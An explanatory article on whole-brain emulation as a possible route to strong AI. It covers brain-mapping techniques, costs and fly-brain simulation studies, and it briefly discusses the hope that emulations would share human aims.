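# Whole-brain emulation as a route to strong AI, and what it would mean for machines' understanding of people

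## What brain emulation is and why it was proposed as a way to strong AI

Whole-brain emulation is the attempt to copy a brain into a computer by recording its nerve cells and the connections between them, then building and running a program in which each part does what the biological part did. A good enough copy should behave as the original did, and for the same reasons. People call the procedure mind uploading when the aim is to keep a particular person's memories and character. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Researchers have built working models that span the brains of a worm, a larval fish and a fruit fly, though Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, considers none of them fully accurate.

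Brain emulation has long been linked to artificial intelligence. For decades nobody knew how to write an intelligent program, but the human brain was a working example of intelligence, so copying it looked like a possible alternative to designing an intelligent program from scratch. Some proponents also hope that a machine built the way people are built would understand people.

### What there is to copy

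A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals from other neurons through branched fibres called dendrites. When enough signals arrive close together, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a longer fibre called the axon. The axon ends at synapses, the contacts where one neuron passes a signal to another. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron either more or less likely to fire. Synapses vary in strength, from those that affect the receiving neuron strongly to those that barely affect it.

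A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap that still shapes the field, puts the number of synapses at 100 trillion or more, over a thousand per neuron. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

A connectome records a brain's connections at a single moment, but those connections change. Synapses strengthen and weaken with use, and over longer periods connections grow and disappear. Learning and memory depend on this lasting change, called plasticity, and a copy without it could form no lasting new memories. Chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine and oxytocin, also change how whole groups of neurons respond, so the same wiring can behave differently in a frightened animal and a calm one. If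 a copy left them out, it would lack much of what produces mood and motivation, which matters a good deal if it is supposed to have human feelings towards others.

### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation produces the outputs by implementing those same causes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary, which can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. The diary holds far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it, so if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory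 or report that there is none.

Recording more of a person's life would not make the diary method work. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that a lifetime record of everything a person sees and does would contain less than 2 × 10^14 bits. They note that this record would have to determine at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, scattered among 10^22 possible connections.

Sandberg and Bostrom also define the difference between simulation and emulation mathematically. Let x(t) be the original system's state at time t, I its input and O(t) its output. A rule f determines the next state from the current state and input, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g turns states into outputs, O(t) = g(x(t)). The copy has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. It simulates the original if, starting from a similar state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It is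 an emulation if F = f as well, under a one-to-one mapping between the two systems' states. A copy of a brain probably cannot strictly meet even the definition of simulation, because three neurons are enough to form a chaotic circuit, in which tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, that the copy's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the copy does is something the original might have done.

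The phrase "at a chosen level of detail" allows a wide range of models. A model can implement the right kind of causes and still get many of them wrong, so Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, measured against the living brain. They also call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons.

How much of the original brain an emulation must preserve depends on its purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a species-generic emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn whatever a human can learn, from an individual one, which also keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. They also list achievements that nobody knows how to test well, such as the copy being conscious or being the same person as the original. A species-generic emulation would be enough for AI. In practice the two kinds may be hard to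 separate, because the procedure they describe begins with a scan of a particular brain, so a first human emulation could turn out to be a copy of a specific person even if nobody intended that. A model built from averages over many brains would avoid this, but it might have a human capacity to learn without having learned anything, so someone would have to raise it.

### Two senses of strong AI

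"Strong AI" here means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, which one can check by observing what a system does. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle used the term for a program that really has a mind. If Searle is right, a machine might do everything a person does without understanding any of it, and so be strong AI only in the first sense.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a short argument that brain emulation will lead to AI. The human brain is a machine. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine. If they do, there will be AI. So, unless a disaster intervenes or people decide against it, there will be AI before long. Each premise has opponents. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that any computational machine could emulate human thought, and Searle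 and Ned Block denied that a successful emulation must have a mind or be intelligent.

Chalmers sets aside the objection from Searle and Block by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. He replies to Dreyfus and Penrose that both allow the brain to be some kind of mechanism, so engineers could in principle build an artificial system that uses the same processes. This reply preserves the conclusion that AI is possible, but it gives less support to emulation as defined here, which is a computer model. If Penrose is right that thought relies on quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce, the artificial system Chalmers has in mind would not be a program on an ordinary computer.

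### The argument of the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulating a brain does not require understanding how it works as a whole. They distinguish functional understanding, which is knowing why a piece of cortex is organised as it is and what that contributes to thought, from detail knowledge, which is knowing how it is organised and how its parts respond to signals. Someone could know all the parts and their interactions without knowing how they produce intelligence. An emulation, they argue, needs a database of the details and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Running those rules then produces the behaviour of the whole. For example, if the brain uses synchronised rhythms to bind features into a single concept, a correct model of the neurons would produce those rhythms even if nobody on the project had heard of them.

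Emulation was attractive in 2008 because it had a well-defined goal and one could extrapolate towards it from existing technology, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom saw no clear measure of how far AI research was from success. Two years later, Chalmers thought the main bottleneck in AI was finding the right algorithms, and that no one had come close. Copying a brain would avoid this problem because the copy would include the brain's algorithms.

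The argument rests on several assumptions. The most open to challenge is scale separation, the idea that at some level between atoms and whole brain regions, finer detail stops mattering and a simplified account of it is enough. Computers have this property, so one can emulate an old machine by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its circuits. Fluid turbulence lacks it, because one cannot predict the large swirls without following the small ones. In the brain, small disturbances can sometimes have large effects. For example, stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision about what it has sensed. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if there is no level below which detail can be simplified. Most of the experts they polled at their 2007 workshop placed this cut-off somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track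 the chemistry inside each cell. The argument also assumes that brain activity is computable, that scientists can understand the smallest parts well enough to model them, and that someone can build a large enough computer, for which the roadmap supplied estimates.

They also concede that some functional understanding is unavoidable, because researchers need theory to tell which data are relevant and must know how a healthy brain behaves to test the copy. So the roadmap's argument replaces the question of how thought works with the question of which details matter. The second question is probably easier, but Zanichelli and colleagues still name it as a central unresolved problem seventeen years later.

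### From early proposals to large projects

The physicist J. D. Bernal imagined in 1929 that people would replace their brains with synthetic parts, cell by cell, and Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956) describes a computer that stores citizens' minds between lives. Sandberg and Bostrom credit the first careful technical analysis to Ralph Merkle, who predicted in 1989 that a complete analysis of the cellular connections in a structure the size of the human brain was only a few decades away. The largest piece of human brain imaged at synaptic resolution so far is about one cubic millimetre. Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* popularised the idea of uploading, and in 1994 the economist Robin Hanson analysed how workers who could be copied might affect an economy.

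Large-scale funding began with Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. His Blue Brain Project ran from 2005 to the end of 2024 and aimed to produce the first biologically detailed reconstruction and simulation of a mouse brain. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* recounts that in 2009 Markram said of a human brain, "we can do it in 10 years". The project's published models were smaller. *In silico voltage-sensitive dye imaging reveals the emergent dynamics of cortical populations* describes a piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 37 million synapses, and Schons cites a later partial rat model of 4.2 million neurons, less than a tenth of the brain. When it closed, Blue Brain listed simulation of the whole mouse brain among its achievements, along with 18 million lines of code. But in the 31,346-neuron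 model, software placed the cells and determined their connections, within limits set by sparse experimental data. The result is a plausible and useful model of a piece of rat cortex, but its wiring is not copied from any actual rat.

The Human Brain Project, a European programme that Markram founded and at first directed, began in 2013. It was promised €1 billion but received €607 million. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023) describes the project's history. Markram said that it could simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. In 2014 more than 150 scientists signed a letter protesting its management and direction, and early the next year its board replaced the three-person executive committee, which included Markram. The project later produced an atlas of around 200 brain structures, a map of one region of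 the hippocampus with some 5 million neurons, and personalised brain models for a trial in epilepsy surgery, but it did not simulate a whole human brain.

Whether the Human Brain Project failed depends on which promise one holds it to. In 2012 it officially described its goal as laying the technical foundation for computer-based brain research, which it arguably did, and a panel of outside experts gave the European Commission a strongly positive verdict, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*. EBRAINS is the data platform that the project left behind, so it has an interest in the matter. Neither project is a decisive test of the roadmap's argument, because without a complete mammalian connectome neither could try what Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed.

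Interest revived in 2023, this time because of progress in AI. Thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire that May, and Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) records their reasoning. Many people now expected human-level AI sooner and worried that it would not share human aims. An emulation might be human-aligned simply because it comes from a human brain. Speeding up emulation could therefore reduce the danger, provided that AI did not arrive too soon, that a concerted effort could speed emulation up, and that the effort did not create other risks. One known risk was that the neuroscience might make AI more capable without making it safer.

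In 2008 emulation was attractive because AI seemed stuck, but by 2023 it was attractive because AI was moving fast. Schons, who led the 2025 report, initially hoped that emulation would make AI safer, but says in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the pace of AI has weakened that hope. Confidence in the science has meanwhile grown. In May 2026 the Allen Institute described human emulation as a matter of when, though probably a few decades off.

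### The claim in steps

The case for emulation as a route to strong AI that understands people comes to this:

1. Scientists can map a human brain in enough detail.
2. They can turn the map into a model that runs as the brain did.
3. The running copy has human abilities, including the social ones.
4. All this happens early enough to affect how strong AI arrives, or else the by-products of the work do.

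If any of the first three steps fails, there will be no working copy of a human brain. But by-products such as a learning rule from a fly or a working model of one brain region could be useful to AI engineers even if nobody ever finishes a human brain. The claim also requires emulation to arrive sooner than Chalmers's argument does. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries, so his argument could be sound even if emulation came far too late to matter.

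"Social abilities" also include three different things, which are predicting what people will do, caring about them, and sharing what they feel. Suppose a friend comes home from a job interview, says that it went fine, and goes quiet. You predict when you work out that it went badly and that she won't want to go out tonight. This draws on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. You care when you want things to go better for her and give up your own evening to keep her company. You share her feelings when your own spirits sink at the sight of her face. A good friend usually does all three, but they can occur separately. A swindler can be very good at predicting a victim without caring about them, a devoted grandparent can care a great deal and completely misread a teenager, and someone upset by another person's distress may simply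 leave the room.

The hope at the Oxfordshire workshop was that software would be aligned because it came from a human brain. This is mostly a hope that the software would care about people. Skill at predicting them would not be enough, since a swindler can predict people without caring about them.

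## Mapping a brain's wiring

To map a brain, researchers have to make its smallest parts visible. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the gap inside a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres across. Zanichelli and colleagues put the necessary resolution at 10 to 20 nanometres per voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. An ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart. Researchers get round this limit by imaging with electrons instead of light or by expanding the tissue, and both methods destroy the brain.

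### Electron microscopy, step by step

The work starts with fixation, in which researchers flush the animal's brain with preservative chemicals as it dies so that the cells keep their shape. They then remove the brain. For electron microscopy, they stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make the outlines of cells stand out.

Some laboratories then slice the tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image each one. Others scan the surface of a block, shave off a thin layer and scan again. The team that mapped the male fruit fly's nervous system cut the tissue into 66 pieces and then used the shaving method, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) report that seven microscopes ran for 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue,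 about the size of a poppy seed, producing 160 trillion voxels.

Software then aligns the images and traces the neurons through them. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a common tracing program, the flood-filling network. This neural network starts from one voxel inside a cell and adds neighbouring voxels until it has filled the cell. Other networks detect synapses. In the male fly, about 82% of the connections the software marked were real, and it found about 81% of the real connections.

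Tracing has to be extremely reliable, because an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. A single mistake can split a neuron in two, which separates a cell from its own axon, or merge two neurons into one, which assigns one cell's connections to another. People therefore check and correct the results, a job called proofreading. For the male fly this took 44 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron. For mammals, human labour has been a bigger obstacle than microscopes. A mouse has some 70 million neurons, which are far larger and more branched than a fly's, and proofreading just the local part of one cortical neuron's axon takes about 40 hours.

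### Expansion microscopy

Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, enlarges tissue with a hydrogel, a water-absorbing polymer like the one in nappies. For ten years it was too coarse to trace every neuron in a piece of brain. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues solved this problem with a method called LICONN, described in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025).

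They preserved mouse brains with a fluid containing a building block of the gel, sliced them, and chemically anchored the proteins so that the gel would pull them apart as it swelled. Heat and chemicals loosened the tissue, which then swelled in water to about four times its original width. A second gel held it at that size while a third swelled it further, to about 16 times. They then added a fluorescent dye that sticks to all kinds of proteins, revealing the shapes of the cells. Two points originally 20 nanometres apart were now about 320 nanometres apart, far enough for a standard light microscope to distinguish them.

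To test whether people could follow axons in these images, Tavakoli and colleagues used mice in which some neurons make a fluorescent marker protein that shows the axons' true paths. Two people who could not see the marker traced 37 stretches of axon, 0.88 millimetres in all, and made one error. That is too little axon to establish an error rate. But if the true rate is close to one error per millimetre, tracing an axon several centimetres long would produce dozens of errors, so LICONN maps will need proofreading too. Flood-filling networks traced the cells about as accurately as they do in electron microscope images.

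### What the images leave out

Electron microscopy shows the shapes of neurons and where they form synapses, but not which receptor molecules sit at each synapse or which ion channels lie along the cell. An emulation needs this information because receptors help set how strongly a synapse acts, and ion channels determine how readily the neuron fires. Software can often use the appearance of a fly neuron's synapses to predict which chemical the neuron releases. This can indicate whether a connection excites or inhibits, but not how strongly.

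Expansion microscopy can show chosen molecules in the same images as the wiring, because antibodies carrying coloured dyes attach to particular proteins. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled one protein found at excitatory synapses and another found at inhibitory ones, so they could tell the two kinds apart directly. They also located calcium channels and part of a receptor for glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter.

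This advantage is real but so far narrow. A microscope can distinguish only a few colours at once, and some proteins no longer bind their antibodies after the heat treatment. Repeated rounds of staining have shown more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain, but Schons warns in Asimov Press that an accurate model of a neuron's activity might need hundreds. Locating a receptor also doesn't measure a connection's strength. Researchers still have to work out how a given set of molecules affects the signal.

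Gap junctions, direct electrical contacts about 2 nanometres wide, are also hard to identify in electron microscope images. LICONN can reveal some of them by labelling the proteins they are made of. Neither method records activity or tracks how a synapse changes. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports cases in flies and worms where the wiring does not match the measured influence of one neuron on another.

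### Reducing the proofreading

Google Research built PATHFINDER to do most of the proofreading on electron microscope images. It proposes many ways of joining fragments into whole neurons. A separate network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, looks at a wider area and scores how plausible each resulting shape is. PATHFINDER then automatically rejects joins that would produce an unlikely neuron. In tests on high-quality images, this raised the amount of tissue proofread per hour 84-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that the gain may be smaller with other tissue or microscopes. Google has since improved the system by adding synthetic neurons to its training data, but in September 2026 Januszewski and Jain still described a fly brain as taking years of human checking.

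E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, tries to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its method, PRISM, uses viruses to carry genes for 18 marker proteins into the brain of a living animal. Each neuron that receives them makes its own combination of the proteins, which acts as a barcode throughout the cell. Researchers then expand the tissue fivefold and stain it in several rounds to read the barcodes. If each marker is either present or absent, 18 of them allow 2^18, or about 262,000, combinations. When a damaged patch of tissue interrupts an axon, the software can check whether the pieces on either side have matching barcodes.

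In *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) used protein barcodes to trace neurons in about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus. Automatic tracing was eight times more accurate than with a single colour, and the software reconnected axons across gaps of hundreds of micrometres.

The main difficulty is getting a readable barcode into every cell. Viruses injected into the bloodstream currently reach perhaps 5 to 20% of the cells in the brain, and the far end of an axon may display a slightly different barcode from the cell body. Duplicate barcodes are a smaller problem. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 markers, about 10 million neurons in a human brain, or roughly one in 8,000, would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, and many of these could be told apart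 by their positions. Unlike PATHFINDER, this method would also require a human donor to receive the viruses before death, because only living neurons can make the proteins.

### The maps so far

| Nervous system | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worm *C. elegans* (1986) | about 300 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Female fruit fly, brain only (FlyWire, 2024) | about 140,000 | about 50 million |
| Female fruit fly, brain and nerve cord (June 2026) | 155,916 | on the order of 100 million |
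| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord (September 2026) | 166,691 | about 125 million between proofread neurons |

John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues in Cambridge made the worm map by combining images from several animals. They had hoped a computer would do the tracing. Gerry Rubin, then a student there and now a senior author of the male fly map, recalls in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that they gave up after about two years and traced the neurons on photographic prints with coloured markers. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms. The map of an adult fly's brain came nearly 40 years after the worm map.

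FlyWire, an international collaboration, mapped the brain of one female fruit fly. A fly's brain controls its legs and wings through the nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, but earlier maps of the brain and cord came from different animals. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, mapped the two together in a single female. A team of 155 proofreaders did 38.6 person-years of work on the map over about 3.5 years. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, published in *Cell* in September, mapped both parts in a male and let researchers identify cell types that only one sex has.

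News reports give different counts of the male fly's synapses, 124 million from UKRI and more than 300 million from International Business Times, probably because they are counting different things. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Berg and colleagues report that software detected 46 million sites that send signals and 312 million that receive them. There are more receiving sites because one sending site in a fly usually faces several receivers. Only 40.1% of those 312 million connections have a proofread neuron at both ends, which comes to about 125 million, a number that Januszewski and Jain also give.

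A "complete" fly connectome contains nearly every neuron but less than half of the detected connections. In the female brain-and-cord map, 18% of synapses have an identified cell on both sides. Most of the missing identifications are on the receiving side, where many synapses sit on tiny branches that nobody has traced back to a neuron. These gaps matter little for research on which types of cell connect, and the female map agrees well with earlier ones on that point. They are a bigger problem for copying an individual brain, where the exact number of synapses between two particular cells may matter.

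No vertebrate brain has reached even this stage. The closest is the larval zebrafish's, which is small and transparent. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one fish, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. Google has released a preliminary version of the combined data, but as of September 2026 the fully proofread map was not yet available.

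In mice, the largest densely traced piece is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, mapped by the MICrONS consortium. It has about 120,000 neurons and 523 million detected synapses, and by early 2025 people had proofread around 2% of the neurons. Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2% of a mouse brain. The human sample, a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, is about a millionth of a human brain. Researchers have identified some 16,000 neurons in it and fully proofread 104.

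### How long imaging would take

The size of the task is easiest to see in microscope-years, the number of years one microscope would need if it never stopped. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. At 10 nanometres per voxel, each cubic millimetre holds 10^15 voxels, so the whole brain holds 5 × 10^17. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and, allowing for interruptions, manage up to 200 million voxels a second:

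5 × 10^17 ÷ (2 × 10^8 per second) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 80 years.

Twenty such microscopes could image a mouse brain in four years, or 80 microscope-years, though nobody has done this. A human brain, at 1,200 cubic centimetres, is 2,400 times as large, so imaging one at the same rate would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

The LICONN experiment used expansion microscopy to image about 0.001 cubic millimetres of tissue, measured before expansion, in 6.5 hours. Running continuously, its microscope would image about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year, so a mouse brain would take 370 years and a human brain roughly 900,000. The microscope is about 12 times slower than the best electron microscopes in voxels per second, but its voxels are taller, so it is less than five times slower by volume.

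It is also a cheap, standard instrument, and nobody had built it for speed. A faster light microscope called ExA-SPIM already records 946 million voxels a second, about 56 times LICONN's rate, though at a resolution much too coarse for tracing every neuron. If engineers could reach that speed at LICONN's resolution, the totals would fall sharply:

| Method | Mouse brain (microscope-years) | Human brain (microscope-years) |
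|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, best current speed | 80 | 190,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, LICONN in 2025 | 370 | 900,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, if 56 times faster | 7 | 16,000 |

Imaging a human brain in five years would take 38,000 electron microscopes, at $0.5 million to $10 million each, or 3,200 of the hypothetical fast light microscopes. The light microscopes would cost less than $1 billion in total if each were priced like an ExA-SPIM today, at $175,000 to $250,000. However, their speed is still a target, and extra rounds of staining to reveal more molecules would multiply the imaging time.

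Storage is a smaller problem. The raw images of a human brain would fill about 2.4 zettabytes, about a seventh of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold without impairing the tracing of neurons, which would reduce the total to about 19 exabytes. The largest commercial data centres hold several exabytes each.

### What it would cost

The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent maps of flies and larval fish cost roughly $100 per neuron, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects about $1 by 2030. These figures cover different animals, so they overstate how far the price of mapping a mammal has fallen. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per mouse neuron. To map a whole brain for $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to be about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.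 Even at $1 per neuron, a human map would cost $86 billion.

Estimates for mapping a whole mouse brain have dropped quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the project would take up to 17 years. In an Asimov Press essay, Schons, who had found brain emulation absurd because of those numbers, now sees a path to a mouse map in about five years for $100 million. Later in the essay, however, the estimate for a first map is in the low hundreds of millions, assuming that proofreading becomes almost fully automatic.

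The higher of Schons's figures is easier to defend. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain held across an entire mouse brain, Wellcome's proofreading bill would shrink to between $83 million and $250 million. Adding Wellcome's imaging costs brings that to roughly $300 million to $550 million. But E11 Bio (2024) budgets another $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons automatically, which would also have to fall. A total of $100 million is less than Wellcome expected to spend on imaging alone, so reaching it would depend on expansion microscopy working cheaply at a scale nobody has tried. A mouse brain has 50,000 times the volume of the PRISM sample and 500,000 times the volume of the LICONN sample.

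Rubin hopes that mapping a mouse brain will take a team of about 50 people, as mapping the fly brain did, even though the mouse has far more neurons. For a human brain, Schons multiplies the mouse cost estimate by a thousand, which gives about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each later one.

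## Turning a wiring map into a working model

A connectome contains no rule for how a neuron responds to the signals it receives, so running the map as a program requires adding one. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did this for FlyWire's map of a female fly's brain. They modeled 127,400 neurons using one of the simplest rules that still produces spikes, then tested the model's predictions in live flies.

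### The neuron equation

Neuroscientists call this rule the leaky integrate-and-fire model. A neuron adds up incoming signals, gradually loses what it has accumulated, and fires if the total gets high enough. Its voltage follows the equation

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

where v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane and dv/dt is how fast it is changing. V_rest is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts. T, the membrane time constant, is 20 milliseconds and determines how quickly the voltage responds. The input from other neurons, g, is also in millivolts. If g is zero, the voltage drifts back to rest, which is the leak. If g is positive, the voltage climbs towards V_rest + g. But the input itself fades, with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds:

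dg/dt = −g / τ

When the voltage reaches a threshold of −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes. Its voltage drops back to −52 millivolts and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike changes the input g of each neuron it reaches by an amount w:

w = (+1 or −1) × number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts

The connectome gives the number of synapses. To set the sign, Shiu and colleagues used software predictions of the transmitter each synapse releases. If more than half of a neuron's sending sites appeared to release GABA or glutamate, they made all its outputs inhibitory (−1). Otherwise they made them excitatory (+1). Every model neuron has the same threshold, time constants and delay, whatever its shape or type. Those values came from earlier work on flies, so only the strength per synapse had to be tuned. They set it to 0.275 millivolts so that when the sugar-sensing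 neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron used in feeding fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

These values determine how much input a neuron needs in order to fire. The gap between rest and threshold is 7 millivolts, and dividing by 0.275 suggests that 26 synapses would be enough. But a synapse adds to g, not directly to v, and g fades before the voltage can catch up. If N synapses act at the same moment on a resting neuron, the solution of the two equations is

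v − V_rest = N × 0.275 × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5)) / 3

with t in milliseconds. The voltage peaks after about 9 milliseconds, at only 16% of N × 0.275. Each synapse therefore contributes at most 0.043 millivolts, and it takes about 160 of them acting at once to make the neuron fire. Steady input needs fewer synapses because the signals overlap. About 50 synapses, each active 100 times a second, would hold the average voltage at the threshold.

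### Tests in live flies

Every neuron in the model is silent until someone stimulates it. When Shiu and colleagues switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis to eat, fired strongly in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired strongly in only 1 run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

They then compared the model with real flies using optogenetics, which gives chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein so that light can switch them on or off. They tested 106 types of neuron from the feeding region of the brain. The model predicted that 11 would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was right about 95% of the types, but guessing "no effect" every time would have scored 87%, because most types have none. Its more impressive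 result was identifying 10 of the 14 effective types with only one false alarm.

Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model instead predicted that these neurons suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Both predictions held in live flies.

The grooming tests show why it helps to simulate a wiring map instead of just reading it. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna, JO-CE and JO-F, connect to the same grooming neuron, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that only JO-CE would activate it strongly, and recordings from flies matched the prediction, although the synapse counts alone might suggest that both groups would activate it. In the model, JO-F also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect, but Shiu and colleagues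 had not tested this explanation in a fly.

Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% were correct, or 84% without the test of 106 types. They tested only two short pathways from sensation to movement, which they chose partly because researchers already knew a lot about them, so the 91% doesn't measure how much of a fly's behavior the model reproduces. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 neurons, fewer than 0.4% of those in the model, and they do not trust the model's absolute firing rates.

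Some of the failures have identifiable causes. A neuron called Phantom promotes feeding in real flies, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. In the model that second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Another neuron, Usnea, strongly affects feeding in flies but not in the model. When the researchers disabled a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the whole neuron were silent. The model leaves out neuropeptides, which are small signalling molecules that can spread well beyond a synapse.

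It also matters whether each connection excites or inhibits the next neuron. Glutamate can do either in flies, and when Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory throughout their model, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding. Shiu now works at Eon Systems, a company that has connected a fly brain model to a simulated body.

### Fitting the unknown values by training

Real neurons differ in how quickly they respond and how strong their synapses are. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried to work out these differences without measuring them. They took the wiring of 64 cell types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion and repeated it across 721 columns covering the centre of the eye's view, which gave them 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Many of these neurons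 do not spike, so the model used smoothly varying voltages.

The unknowns were the time constant and resting voltage of each cell type, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. Because all neurons of a type shared the same values, there were only 734 numbers to find, compared with more than a million without the connectome.

Lappalainen and colleagues found the 734 numbers the way engineers train an artificial neural network. They played film clips to the model's light-sensing cells, compared its estimate of how each part of the picture was moving with the true motion, and adjusted the numbers to reduce the error. A second network converted the neurons' activity into the estimate. It received the activity from only one instant at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings from fly neurons.

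Researchers trained 50 models with identical wiring and compared the 10 best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The median prediction of those 10 models was correct for all 32 cell types already known to respond more to light or to dark. The models also correctly predicted which neurons detect the direction of motion.

Models with the correct wiring but random values still predicted the cells' light and dark preferences well. They were poor at predicting direction preferences, which depend on comparing what the eye sees now with what it saw a moment ago.

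The method only works if researchers know what a circuit does, because they have to train the model on that task. They know that some fly circuits detect motion, but nobody could write down a training task for most of the human brain. The wiring was also assembled from several partial maps, so the model represented a typical fly's vision rather than copying one animal's.

### Why one map fits many behaviours

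The 50 models began with the same wiring and learned the same task, yet ended up with different values. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues described the general problem seven years earlier in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* (2017). Even with the best available wiring data, a network model of spiking neurons is underconstrained, meaning that the data do not determine its remaining values.

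A circuit of two neurons shows why synapse strength matters. Suppose each neuron receives the same outside input I and inhibits the other, so that its firing rate is I minus w times the other's rate, or zero if that is negative. If w is 0.5, both settle at two-thirds of I. If w is 2, any small lead grows until one neuron fires at rate I and the other falls silent. Both circuits could have the same number of synapses, because w also depends on how strong each synapse is.

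Recording some of the neurons helps rule out wrong values. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studied how many neurons must be recorded. The researchers built an artificial "teacher" network to stand in for a brain, then gave a "student" network the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons. They trained the student to match the activity of a small sample of the teacher's neurons and checked whether it could predict the activity of the rest. Its predictions were far better than chance, including when the wiring came from real fly circuits. A student trained without the teacher's wiring failed to predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons.

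The number of neurons researchers had to record depended not on the size of the network but on the dimensionality of its activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe it. If the activity of a thousand neurons always rises and falls together, one number describes them all. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates about 30 dimensions in the worm, hundreds in the zebrafish and between 10,000 and 1 million in the mouse. Researchers can already record about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex at once, so modeling a mouse's brain may not require recording every neuron.

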